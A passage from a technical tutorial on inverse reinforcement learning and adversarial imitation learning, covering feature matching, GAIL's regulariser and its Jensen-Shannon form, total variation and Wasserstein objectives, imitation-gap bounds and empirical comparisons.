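Knowing the signs also removes the effect of the uneven sample. On the ten demonstrations, "always A" gives a right-room average of 0.45 against the recorded 0.54, and the learner gains nothing by closing the difference. But it would play A whatever the demonstrations contained, because a single feature of known sign already defines an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The demonstrations matter only when there are several features to trade off. Syed and Schapire also propose a version with no expert, which finds the policy with the best worst-case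 feature average.

A designer who doesn't know the signs of the feature weights can add the negative of every feature. The penalty is then $\max_i|\phi_i(\pi)-\phi_i(\pi_E)|$, so the learner again tries to match the expert's feature expectations.

### Finding the policy

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm builds a list of policies. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin is small enough, then returns a rule for choosing a policy from the list at random, with probabilities that bring the average features as close as possible to the expert's.

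On the ten demonstrations, with the right-room feature and "always B" as the initial policy, the algorithm takes one round. "Always B" has a feature average of 0.9, above the recorded 0.54, so the algorithm makes the right room costly. The best response is "always A", with an average of 0.45. The recorded average lies between these two, so no weight makes the expert better than both policies. A lottery that picks "always A" with probability 0.8 and "always B" with probability 0.2 matches 0.54 exactly. It has the same occupancy measure as the ordinary policy with $q=0.2$.

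Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of rounds grows like $k\log k$ in the number of features. Syed and Schapire reduce this to $\log k$ by raising the weight of each feature on which the latest policy did badly, but each round still requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. Syed and colleagues replace the loop with one linear program that minimises the largest excess on any feature, subject to the flow constraints. This was up to a hundred times faster in their experiments, but the program has a variable for every state-action pair.

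Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, avoid both the inner loop and the table of pairs. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. Run the current policy, average its features, and set the weights to $\hat w=\Delta/\|\Delta\|$. (For the simplex, put all the weight on the feature with the largest excess.)
2. Take one policy gradient step, treating $\hat w\cdot f$ as a fixed cost.

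Holding the weights fixed in the second step looks like an approximation, since they depend on the policy. To see that the gradient is nevertheless exact, differentiate the distance with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta\|\phi(\pi_\theta)-\phi(\pi_E)\|=\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}\cdot\nabla_\theta\,\phi(\pi_\theta)=\nabla_\theta\big(\hat w\cdot\phi(\pi_\theta)\big)\Big|_{\hat w\text{ fixed}}.$$

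The right-hand side is the gradient of an ordinary expected cost. Up to the factor $1-\gamma$, it equals $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,Q(s_t,a_t)\big]$, where $Q$ is the expected future cost under $\hat w$, without an entropy term. Any reinforcement learning method that estimates this gradient from sampled runs can be used. Ho and colleagues use trust region policy optimisation, which limits how much the action probabilities can change in one update. In one of their environments, an iteration took 8 to 9 seconds for both imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning with a known cost, so fitting the weights added almost no time.

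The demonstrations also have to supply only $k$ averages, whereas exact matching on Ant needed a frequency for each of $10^{119}$ pairs. A state that no demonstration covers still has feature values, so the weights assign it a cost. For example, driving too fast can be assigned a high cost even on an unfamiliar street.

This approach does not guarantee a global optimum, because the objective is convex in the occupancy measure but generally not in the parameters of a policy network. On gridworlds with 4,096 states, where the linear program finds the true optimum, the gradient method's policies achieved at least 98% of the optimal performance. With 65,536 states, the gradient method took about 4 minutes, while the linear program took an average of 10. These tests used policies stored as tables, so they are weak evidence of how well the method works with neural networks.

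Ho and colleagues also trained networks in a driving simulator with 610 sensor readings as input. They judged the results similar to the human demonstrations, but the network that imitated an evasive driver averaged 110 km/h against the human's 150. The network that imitated an aggressive driver came closer, averaging 148 against 158.

### What a match guarantees

The imitation gap is the learner's expected cost minus the expert's, under the true cost. Suppose the true cost is a combination of the features, $c^*=w^*\cdot f$. Then

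$$\text{gap}=\frac{w^*\cdot\Delta}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;\frac{\|w^*\|\,\|\Delta\|}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the features match exactly, the gap is zero for every possible $w^*$. The learner does not need the true weights, and Abbeel and Ng stress that their algorithm may not find them. For the simplex, the corresponding bound is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_i\Delta_i$, which limits only how much worse the learner can be than the expert.

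The bound for the ball is the tightest possible if we know only that the true weights lie in the ball. If the features do not match, the cost with weights $\Delta/\|\Delta\|$ is in the class, and under it the learner is worse than the expert by exactly $\|\Delta\|/(1-\gamma)$.

A learner with a zero gap has the same cost as the expert but may behave differently. If the true cost is in the class and the expert is the only optimal policy for it, the learner must behave like the expert, because no other policy does as well. Otherwise, many different policies may have a zero gap. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells with four actions and 64 features, one for each block of 16 by 16 cells. A policy has three free probabilities per cell, or 49,152 in total, and matching the expert's features imposes 64 equations. For an expert that randomised in every cell, at least 49,088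 degrees of freedom would remain. This freedom is harmless if the true cost is in the class, because every policy that matches the expert's features then has the same true cost.

### When the true cost is outside the class

Suppose the racing driver from the earlier example steers left around the obstacle half the time and right the other half. The only feature is the steering angle, with values −1 for left, 0 for straight and 1 for right, so the expert's average angle is 0. A learner that always drives straight into the obstacle also has an average angle of 0, so it has the same average cost as the expert under every permitted cost function.

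The true cost, 1 for going straight and 0 for turning, is not a multiple of the angle. Adding the squared angle as a second feature fixes this, because the true cost is then 1 minus the squared angle, and the constant 1 is the same for all policies. The expert's average angle is 0 and its average squared angle is 1. The only policy that matches both averages is the one that turns left half the time and right half the time.

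The same failure occurs whenever the expert plays every action with positive probability and the true cost is not a combination of the features, even after adding terms, such as constants and shaping costs, that contribute the same total to every policy's cost. By linear algebra, there is then a change $v$ in occupancy that satisfies the flow equations and preserves every feature average but alters the true cost. Because the expert plays every action with positive probability, we can add a small multiple of $v$ to its occupancy without making any entry negative. The result is the occupancy of a policy that matches every feature average. If we choose the sign of $v$ so that the true cost rises, this policy is worse than the expert.

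Features that nearly capture the true cost still give some protection. If $c^*=w^*\cdot f+\varepsilon$, where the residual $\varepsilon(s,a)$ is never larger than $\varepsilon_{\max}$ in size, then

$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\frac{\|w^*\|\,\|\Delta\|+2\,\varepsilon_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

because the absolute differences between two occupancy measures sum to at most 2. Abbeel and Ng call this a "graceful degradation", and Syed and Schapire's analysis contains the same residual term. The bound can be very loose, however. Suppose the true cost in the two-room example is 1 for each step in the right room, and the only feature is being at the start. The residual is then 1 in the right room and the bound is 20, although no policy's total cost can exceed 10. The actual gap at $q=0.5$ is 2.25.

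Ho and Ermon explain the failure through Proposition 3.2, which implies that the expert's behaviour has to be encoded as a cost in the class. In the obstacle example, the permitted costs can favour left, favour right or treat all three actions alike, but none makes the middle cost more than both sides. Ho and Ermon conclude that the features need very careful design. When they later tried both weight sets on Ant, the resulting policies did worse than random ones. The tests by Ho and colleagues with moving targets avoided this difficulty because the true cost was a combination of the features the learner used.

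### What entropy selects from a class that is too small

In the obstacle example, entropy breaks the tie among the policies with an average angle of 0 by favouring the most random one, which takes each action with probability one third. That policy crashes less often than a learner that always goes straight, but still far too often.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show in their 2026 paper what this choice amounts to for any class of costs. With perfect knowledge of the expert, inverse reinforcement learning is equivalent to cloning restricted to the policies that some cost in the class can produce. It therefore returns whichever of these policies has the smallest trajectory divergence from the expert. (With $n$ demonstrations and linear rewards, the additional divergence shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.)

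For the driver, a weight $w$ on the angle makes the probabilities of left, straight and right proportional to $e^{w}$, 1 and $e^{-w}$. The divergence from the expert is 0.41 at $w=0$ and 0.71 at $w=1$. Favouring one side lowers the divergence by making the driver go straight less often, but raises it by more because the other turn becomes rare.

The closest policy in the class may still be far from the expert's. With the right-room feature and a weight of at most 1, the class can produce any $q$ between 0.011 and 0.989, so a learner that knows the expert's true occupancy ends up at 0.011, with a divergence of 0.011. With the start feature, the class can produce only $q=0.5$, and the divergence is 0.69.

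Entropy also weakens the guarantee slightly when the true cost is in the class. The learner minimises the distance minus its entropy. Copying the expert would give zero distance and the expert's entropy, so the learner's distance can be at most the amount by which its entropy exceeds the expert's. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use this argument to bound the imitation gap by the entropy weight times the largest difference in entropy between any two policies, plus a term for sampling error. For the right-room feature with the true expert, the learner's distance is 0.0049 and its entropy exceeds the expert's by 0.0060. Reducing the entropy weight tightens the bound, and setting it to zero removes this part of the gap but brings back the ties.

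## Costs limited in size or smoothness

Costs built from features can fail when the true cost is not a combination of those features. To avoid choosing features, we can allow any function of state and action whose values are limited in size or in how quickly they change between similar situations. Both limits are indicator regularisers, and their conjugates are multiples of two standard distances between distributions.

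### Bounded costs and total variation

If the cost of each state-action pair can be anything between $-B$ and $B$, the conjugate is $B\sum|x(s,a)|$, where $x$ is again the learner's occupancy minus the expert's. The total variation distance is half the sum of absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\rho_\pi,\rho_{\pi_E})=\tfrac12\sum_{s,a}\big|\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\big|.$$

The total variation distance (TV) between two agents' occupancies is 0 if the occupancies are the same and 1 if the agents never visit the same state-action pair. The conjugate is $2B\cdot\mathrm{TV}$, as Garg and colleagues list it.

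The limit has to apply to the absolute value of the cost. If rewards had a ceiling but no floor, costs could be arbitrarily high. Both occupancies sum to one, so if they differ at all, the learner visits some state-action pair more often than the expert does. Raising the cost of that pair without limit makes the penalty infinite, just as it is with no regularisation.

Adding a constant to every cost does not change the objective, so only the width of the permitted range matters. If the range has width $w$, the objective is $w\cdot\mathrm{TV}$, where $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses costs between −1 and 1, so its objective is twice the total variation distance. With costs between 0 and 1, the objective equals the distance.

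The cost that attains the maximum takes one of its extreme values at every mismatch, however small, and ignores how similar two situations are. If the expert stands at one end of a corridor, a learner five steps away and a learner fifty steps away both have a total variation distance of 1 from the expert.

### Limited slopes and the Wasserstein distance

A limit on slope takes similarity into account. Choose a distance $d(y,z)$ between state-action pairs, and allow only costs that satisfy

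$$|c(y)-c(z)|\le K\,d(y,z)\quad\text{for all pairs } y,z.$$

Such a function is called $K$-Lipschitz. Its values can be as large as we like far away, but they cannot change abruptly.

The conjugate is $K$ times the Wasserstein-1 distance, $W_1$. Picture the learner's occupancy as a pile of sand and the expert's as the shape the pile should have. A transport plan $\Gamma(y,z)$ gives the amount of sand to move from $y$ to $z$, and $W_1$ is the smallest possible total of amount times distance. For any plan and any permitted cost,

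$$\sum_{y}\big(\rho_\pi(y)-\rho_{\pi_E}(y)\big)c(y)=\sum_{y,z}\Gamma(y,z)\big(c(y)-c(z)\big)\le K\sum_{y,z}\Gamma(y,z)\,d(y,z).$$

No permitted cost can therefore give the learner an excess above $K\cdot W_1$. Linear programming duality shows, for $K=1$, that some cost reaches this value. The dual of the transport problem maximises $\sum\rho_\pi u+\sum\rho_{\pi_E}v$ subject to $u(y)+v(z)\le d(y,z)$. For a given $v$, the best $u$ is $u(y)=\min_z\,(d(y,z)-v(z))$, which is 1-Lipschitz because $d$ obeys the triangle inequality. The best $v$ for this $u$ is $-u$, so the dual maximises $\sum(\rho_\pi-\rho_{\pi_E})u$ over 1-Lipschitz costs $u$. This is Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, which Zhu and colleagues use to connect optimal transport with adversarial imitation.

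In the corridor, $W_1$ is 5 for the nearer learner and 50 for the farther one, so the objective improves as the learner approaches the expert. Total variation is the special case of $W_1$ in which any two distinct pairs are distance 1 apart.

### A common form and its guarantee

Both distances are integral probability metrics. An integral probability metric is the largest difference in average value between two distributions over a class $\mathcal{F}$ of test functions:

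$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(P,Q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\big|\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\big|.$$

If the class contains $-f$ whenever it contains $f$, the absolute value is unnecessary and the metric equals the conjugate of an indicator regulariser. The feature classes with weights in a ball also fit this form. Unlike most feature classes, the bounded and Lipschitz classes are large enough that the metric is zero only if the occupancies are equal.

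The argument that bounded the imitation gap for features works for all of these classes. If the true cost $c^*$ is in the class, then

$$\text{imitation gap}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_\pi-\rho_{\pi_E}\big)\,c^*\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_\pi-\rho_{\pi_E}\big)\,c.$$

For bounded costs the right side is $2B\cdot\mathrm{TV}/(1-\gamma)$, and for Lipschitz costs it is $K\cdot W_1/(1-\gamma)$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. If true costs lie between 0 and 1, the discount is 0.99 and the total variation distance is 0.01, then the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most 1, where the maximum possible total is 100.

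The assumption that true costs are bounded is mild, since a designer can often name a range without knowing which features matter. Limiting the slope is a stronger assumption, because the designer must also choose a distance measure under which nearby situations have similar costs.

A third class of smooth costs uses a kernel, which measures how similar two state-action pairs are. If the class is a ball of functions built from the kernel, the best cost has a formula. Its value at any state-action pair is proportional to the pair's average similarity to the learner's visits minus the pair's average similarity to the expert's. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses a cost of this form in an algorithm called AdRIL. AdRIL outperformed Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) on all the simulated control tasks tested in the paper.

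### Matching rewards or action values

The bound grows linearly with the horizon. Swamy and colleagues (2021) explain when to expect linear growth and when to expect worse. They consider runs of $T$ steps without a discount, and call the average of a test function a moment. The approach above matches reward moments, which means it compares averages of functions of a single state-action pair over the learner's visits and the expert's. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest mismatch per step over test functions between −½ and ½, and true costs lie between −1 and 1, the gap between the learner's expected total cost and the expert's is at most $2\varepsilon T$.

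A learner can instead match action values. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected future cost of playing $a$ in $s$ and then following the learner's policy (with no entropy term). Start with the learner's policy and replace its decisions with the expert's one step at a time, beginning with the first. Each replacement changes the expected total cost by the difference between the $Q^\pi$ values of the two agents' actions, in the states that the expert reaches. Adding up the changes gives

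$$\text{gap}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)}\big[Q^\pi(s_t,a)\big]-Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big)\Big].$$

The right side averages only over the expert's states, so a learner can work from recordings without acting in the environment. But one action can affect every later step, so $Q^\pi$ can be as large as $T$. The same mismatch $\varepsilon$, measured with test functions scaled down to lie between −½ and ½, allows a gap of up to $2\varepsilon T^2$. Behavioural cloning belongs to this family.

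The cliff example shows where the extra factor comes from. One wrong action sends the agent to the bottom of a cliff, where it incurs a cost of 1 per step for the rest of the run. Suppose a run has 100 steps, and the learner falls with probability 0.1 at the first step but otherwise copies the expert. Its expected cost is about 10. The learner's average error rate over the 100 states the expert visits is 0.001, but its occupancy differs from the expert's by about 0.1, because it spends on average a tenth of its time at the bottom. The difference in occupancy is therefore about a hundred times the average error rate.

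Matching rewards is a harder optimisation problem than choosing actions with the expert's states held fixed. In a tree where every action leads to a new state, a deterministic learner with $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions must choose among $|\mathcal{A}|^T$ trajectories to match rewards. If the expert's states are fixed, it makes $T$ separate choices, with $|\mathcal{A}|T$ options in all. A small $\varepsilon$ may also be hard to reach. At a cliff, the learner may have to make mistakes ever more rarely to keep the occupancy mismatch constant as runs get longer.

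Another method is to let the learner act during training and have the expert say what it would have done in the states the learner reached. The gap is then at most $\varepsilon HT$, where $H$ bounds the damage one mistake does if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover in a step or two, $H$ is small and the bound is close to the one for reward matching. At the cliff even the expert cannot recover, so $H$ is about $T$.

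Xu and colleagues compared total variation matching with cloning on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using a single demonstration. The table gives the average imitation gap. A negative gap means the learner scored higher than the expert.

| Steps per run | Cloning | Total variation matching |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 16 |
| 500 | 571 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 6,241 | −32 |

The gap for matching shows no clear growth with the horizon, although the bound allows linear growth. Xu and colleagues explain this with a simplified problem like the earlier pit example, in which any wrong action leads permanently to states with no reward. To match the expert's later visits, the learner must act correctly at every step but the last. They also construct problems in which the agent can never leave its first state. Later visits then don't depend on earlier actions, and the worst-case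 gap grows linearly.

### The two rooms with bounded costs

On the ten demonstrations, the learner's total variation distance from the recordings is

$$\mathrm{TV}=0.1q+|0.45q-0.09|.$$

The first term comes from playing B, which the expert never did, and the second from the mismatch in the rooms.

| $q$ | Mismatch in the start state | Mismatch in the rooms | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
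| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.045 | 0.075 |

The minimum is at $q=0.2$, as with the right-room feature, so the learner again copies the chance excess of right-room visits by playing B. With the expert's true occupancy, the distance would be $0.55q$ and the learner would always play A. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) identifies the weakness, which is that the recorded frequencies ignore the transition probabilities. In this example, those probabilities would show that A leads to each room equally often.

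A larger discount $\gamma$, and so a longer horizon, gives more weight to where an action leads relative to the action itself. Raising $q$ from zero adds mismatch in the start state at a rate of $1-\gamma$ and removes it from the rooms at a rate of $\gamma/2$. The learner therefore copies the excess if $\gamma$ is above 2/3 and ignores it if $\gamma$ is below that.

Entropy moves the learner away from $q=0.2$ only when $B$ is below about 0.126. At $B=0.1$, $q$ rises to 0.25. Unlike the unregularised problem, this one has a finite solution. With $B=1$, the recovered cost is −1 for A and 1 for B, and the cost of each step is 0.14 lower in the right room than in the left. The recovered cost therefore represents the uneven split as a slight preference for the right room.

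Suppose that each step in the right room really costs 1. The expert's expected total is 4.5 and the learner's is 5.4, a gap of 0.9. The guarantee uses the learner's distance from the expert, not from the recordings. By the triangle inequality, this is at most the learner's distance from the recordings, 0.02, plus the recordings' distance from the expert, 0.09. The resulting bound is 1.1, close to the actual gap. For a learner that always plays A, the same calculation gives 1.8, although the actual gap is zero. Selecting the policy with the lower bound would therefore pick the worse one.

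Under the Wasserstein distance, the answer depends on the geometry. Put A and B at distance 1 from each other, the two rooms at distance $D$, and the start state far from both rooms. Then

$$W_1=0.1q+D\,|0.45q-0.09|.$$

If $D$ is above 2/9, the learner again plays B a fifth of the time. If $D$ is smaller, it always plays A, because sand moved between the rooms travels only a short distance. Treating the rooms as nearly interchangeable, by choosing a small $D$, therefore protects the learner from this sampling error, but it weakens the guarantee if the rooms have very different true costs. With $D=0.1$, the slope limit must be at least $K=10$ to allow a cost of 1 in one room and 0 in the other.

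### Enforcing the limits in a neural network

The size of a cost network's output is easy to limit by passing it through a function such as the hyperbolic tangent, which stays between −1 and 1. Garg and colleagues learn $Q$ rather than the cost, so they bound $Q$ instead. If rewards lie between −½ and ½, then $|Q|\le(\tfrac12+\log|\mathcal{A}|)/(1-\gamma)$, but keeping $Q$ within this bound does not keep rewards between −½ and ½. With two actions and a discount of 0.9, the bound is about 11.9, which still permits rewards as large as 22.

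Slope limits are harder to enforce, and most methods only approximate them. A gradient penalty measures the slope of the cost network at sampled points, usually between an expert's data point and a learner's, and adds a term such as $(\|\nabla c\|-1)^2$ to the loss. The network can still be steep at points that aren't sampled. This penalty also isn't convex in the cost, so Proposition 3.2 doesn't cover it. For example, a cost that rises with slope 1 and one that falls with slope 1 both have zero penalty, but their average is flat and has a penalty of 1. Penalising only slopes above 1, or penalising $\|\nabla c\|^2$, would restore convexity.

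Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Each layer then has a slope of at most 1, and if the activation functions also meet this limit, the whole network does. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the same reasoning about composed functions to bound the slope of its reward. The limit holds everywhere, but it can be stricter than necessary because the layers may never all stretch the same input by their maximum.

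Gradient penalties also set the distance $d$, often without the designer noticing. They measure slope per unit of Euclidean distance in the network's input, so two states count as similar if their coordinates are close. Two points on opposite sides of a wall may be close in this sense but many steps apart.

*Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan et al., 2026) first trains a representation of states in which distance reflects how easily an agent can get from one state to another. This training needs only 10,000 transitions from random behaviour, and the imitation itself uses one expert trajectory without actions. On four simulated robots, the average score was 99 with the learned representation and 74 with raw states, while the experts scored between 88 and 117. Almost all the improvement came from two of the robots, Walker2D and Ant. In two mazes, moderate noise in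 the starting position made the raw-state version fail completely but barely affected the version with the learned representation.

The better distance may not explain all of this, because the cost network also receives different inputs, which may be easier to learn from. An older Wasserstein method's average fell from 90 to 53 when it used the same representation.

Other methods compute a transport plan directly, so they can use any distance. Computing an exact plan between two sets of $N$ points takes time roughly proportional to $N^3\log N$. Zhu and colleagues describe two faster options. Sinkhorn's algorithm adds an entropy term to the transport problem and solves it by repeated rescaling, with each round taking time proportional to $N^2$. Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning greedily matches each new state-action pair to the nearest unmatched expert data. The greedy plan's transport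 cost is at least that of the optimal plan, so it gives an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance. This method needs no adversarial training, but the reward for an action depends on which expert data the learner has already matched.

### A large comparison of regularisers

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) tested how much these devices help in practice. The team trained more than 500,000 agents on ten combinations of task and dataset. Five involved simulated walking or running, and five involved a robotic hand opening a door, hammering a nail or turning a pen. Each dataset had 11 demonstrations, from which the team kept only every twentieth state-action pair.

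"What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?" varied more than 50 design choices at random, including seven regularisers for the discriminator, the network that distinguishes the learner from the expert and supplies the cost. Varying the choices together is fairer than changing one at a time, because the best value of one often depends on the others. For each option, the paper reported the 95th percentile of performance, which estimates the best result a user would get from trying about 13 random configurations.

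Spectral normalisation did best overall. Gradient penalties did slightly worse, on par with dropout and weight decay, two standard regularisers from supervised learning. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On the four easiest tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant), regularisers helped little or not at all. They mattered more on Humanoid and the hand tasks, and more with human demonstrations than with those from trained agents.

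The learning rate accounts for part of the difference. Without a regulariser, the discriminator worked best at a learning rate of one millionth, at least a hundred times lower than the best rate for the policy. Training the discriminator slowly apparently had some of the same effect as regularising it. Orsini and colleagues got excellent results without a gradient penalty on the same tasks for which an earlier study had concluded that one was necessary. The earlier study used only one configuration.

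These results provide little evidence on whether the Wasserstein distance is a better target than others. The study's standard discriminator loss was cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, so the slope limits were added to a different objective. Dropout worked about as well as a gradient penalty, although it sets no fixed limit on the slope. A simpler explanation is that all these methods stop the discriminator from memorising a small dataset. The best target slope for gradient penalties also varied. A target of 1 was slightly better on most tasks, but 0 was much better for hammering with human demonstrations.

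### Costs that act as safety barriers

A designer can also combine a slope limit with other knowledge about the cost. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, restrict the cost to a form used in control theory to keep robots safe. A barrier function $h(s)$ is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Their reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

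$$h(s')-h(s)+\alpha(h(s)),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. If the robot keeps this quantity from going negative, $h$ may fall quickly deep inside the safe region but must stop falling at its edge.

They present the restriction as a choice of Ho and Ermon's regulariser and add a gradient penalty. Some limit on scale is necessary, because if $h$ has the right signs then so does $100h$. No unsafe states are labelled, so in training they treat the expert's states as safe and the learner's as unsafe.

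With the default choice, $\alpha(h)=kh$, the total discounted reward over an infinite run is a term that depends only on the starting state, plus $(k+1/\gamma-1)$ times the discounted sum of $h$ over all later states. A learner that optimises the whole run therefore ranks policies as if its reward were just $h$. The barrier form can matter more for a planner that looks only a few steps ahead, because the terms do not cancel in the same way over a short plan.

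In a simulated maze with a wall that was absent during training, GAIL collided in 20.5% of runs on average, with large differences between training seeds. A method that plans ahead with a model collided in 12.3%. With the barrier form, neither collided, but the planner's average reward dropped from 0.455 to 0.338. On a small robotic car, each version had 20 trials:

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided |
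|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0 | 10 |
| GAIL with barrier | 1 | 0 |
| Planner | 0 | 6 |
| Planner with barrier | 13 | 0 |

With GAIL, the barrier prevented collisions but did not produce a useful driver. With the planner, it both reduced collisions and improved the driving. Vishwakarma and colleagues warn that the barrier can be too cautious if the demonstrations cover only a few of the safe ways to do a task, because training then treats the others as unsafe.

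## A penalty averaged over expert data: generative adversarial imitation learning

Limits on the size or slope of a cost are the same wherever the expert went, and a designer has to choose them in advance. Ho and Ermon wanted a regulariser that would allow almost any cost function and adjust itself to the demonstrations. The one they propose averages a penalty $g$ over the expert's data:

$$\psi_{\mathrm{GA}}(c)=\begin{cases}\displaystyle\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\,g\big(c(s,a)\big)&\text{if every cost is negative}\\[4pt]+\infty&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad g(x)=-x-\log(1-e^{x}).$$

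The subscript stands for "generative adversarial". The penalty on a pair depends on its cost as follows:

| Cost $x$ | −5 | −3 | −0.69 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty $g(x)$ | 5.01 | 3.05 | 1.39 | 2.45 | 4.62 |

The penalty is lowest when the cost is $-\log 2$, about −0.69. It grows without limit as the cost nears zero, so the cost player can assign a cost close to zero without a large penalty only at pairs that the expert rarely visits. As the cost becomes more negative, the penalty grows roughly in proportion to the size of the cost. Pairs that the expert never visits have no penalty.

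Each part of the definition stops the objective from growing without limit. If costs could be positive, the cost player would indefinitely raise the cost of any pair that only the learner visits, since the penalty there is zero. Without the term $-x$ in $g$, the cost player would indefinitely lower the cost of any pair that the expert visits more often than the learner.

### From the penalty to a classifier

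The conjugate $\psi_{\mathrm{GA}}^*$ splits into a separate problem for each state-action pair. At one pair, the cost player maximises

$$(\rho_\pi-\rho_{\pi_E})\,c-\rho_{\pi_E}\big(-c-\log(1-e^{c})\big)=\rho_\pi\,c+\rho_{\pi_E}\log(1-e^{c}).$$

Now write $D=e^{c}$, which lies between 0 and 1 because $c$ is negative. Adding up the pairs gives

$$\psi_{\mathrm{GA}}^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_{\pi_E})=\max_{D}\;\sum_{s,a}\Big(\rho_\pi(s,a)\log D(s,a)+\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big).$$

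This is the objective of a classifier. Suppose a discriminator sees equal numbers of pairs from the learner and the expert, and $D$ is its estimate of the probability that a pair came from the learner. The logistic loss charges it $-\log D$ for a learner's pair and $-\log(1-D)$ for an expert's pair. The conjugate is therefore the lowest achievable total loss with its sign reversed, and a learner that minimises it makes the discriminator's task as hard as possible. The cost function is the log of the discriminator's output, $c=\log D$. (Many later papers define $D$ as the probability that the pair came from the expert, which swaps $D$ and $1-D$ in every formula.)

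Setting the derivative at each pair to zero gives the best discriminator,

$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)+\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)}.$$

If the learner and the expert visit a state-action pair equally often, $D^*$ is ½ and the cost is −0.69. The cost rises to −0.29 if the learner visits the pair three times as often as the expert, and falls to −1.39 if it visits a third as often. At a pair that only the learner visits, the cost approaches its maximum of zero.

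Substituting $D^*$ back, with $m$ for the average of the two occupancies, gives

$$\psi_{\mathrm{GA}}^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_{\pi_E})=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,m)+\mathrm{KL}(\rho_{\pi_E}\,\|\,m)}_{J}-2\log 2.$$

$J$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence as Ho and Ermon write it, without the factor of ½ that most texts put in front of each term. It is zero if the occupancies are equal and $2\log2$, about 1.39, if the agents never visit the same state-action pair. The mismatch penalty is therefore always finite, whereas with a constant regulariser it can be infinite. Only the expert's occupancy minimises it, whereas with most feature classes other occupancies can too.

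### Regularisers from other losses

The logistic loss is one choice among many. Proposition A.1 of Ho and Ermon starts from any strictly decreasing convex loss $\phi$. The classifier gives each pair a score $z$, where a high score means "learner", and pays $\phi(z)$ if the pair came from the learner and $\phi(-z)$ if it came from the expert. Define the cost as $c=-\phi(z)$ and the penalty on expert pairs as

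$$g_\phi(c)=-c+\phi(-z),\qquad z=\phi^{-1}(-c).$$

The same cancellation as before leaves $-\rho_\pi\phi(z)-\rho_{\pi_E}\phi(-z)$ at each state-action pair, so the conjugate is again the negative of the minimum expected loss. With $\phi(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$, the construction gives back $\psi_{\mathrm{GA}}$.

An exponential loss, $\phi(z)=e^{-z}$, gives $g(c)=-c-1/c$. The best cost is $-\sqrt{\rho_{\pi_E}/\rho_\pi}$, and the conjugate is $\sum(\sqrt{\rho_\pi}-\sqrt{\rho_{\pi_E}})^2-2$, a version of the Hellinger distance. *On surrogate loss functions and f-divergences* (Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, 2009) works out this correspondence for classification in general. Every loss of this form produces an f-divergence, and many losses can produce the same one.

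The hinge loss, $\max(0,1-z)$, produces the total variation distance. It is flat for scores above 1, so it does not meet the conditions of Proposition A.1, but the proposition's formula still works. The resulting penalty is constant for costs between −2 and 0 and grows as costs fall below −2. Up to a constant, this penalty has the same conjugate as a regulariser that allows any cost in a range of width 2.

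Proposition A.1 produces only divergences that are symmetric between the learner and the expert. Replacing $z$ with $-z$ swaps their roles in the expected loss, so exchanging the two leaves the minimum over all scores unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues use this symmetry to rule out the Kullback-Leibler divergence in either direction.

Ghasemipour and colleagues remove the restriction by dropping the classifier. An f-divergence has the form $\sum\rho_{\pi_E}\,f(\rho_\pi/\rho_{\pi_E})$ for a convex function $f$. They take the regulariser

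$$\psi_f(c)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\,\big(f^*(c(s,a))-c(s,a)\big),$$

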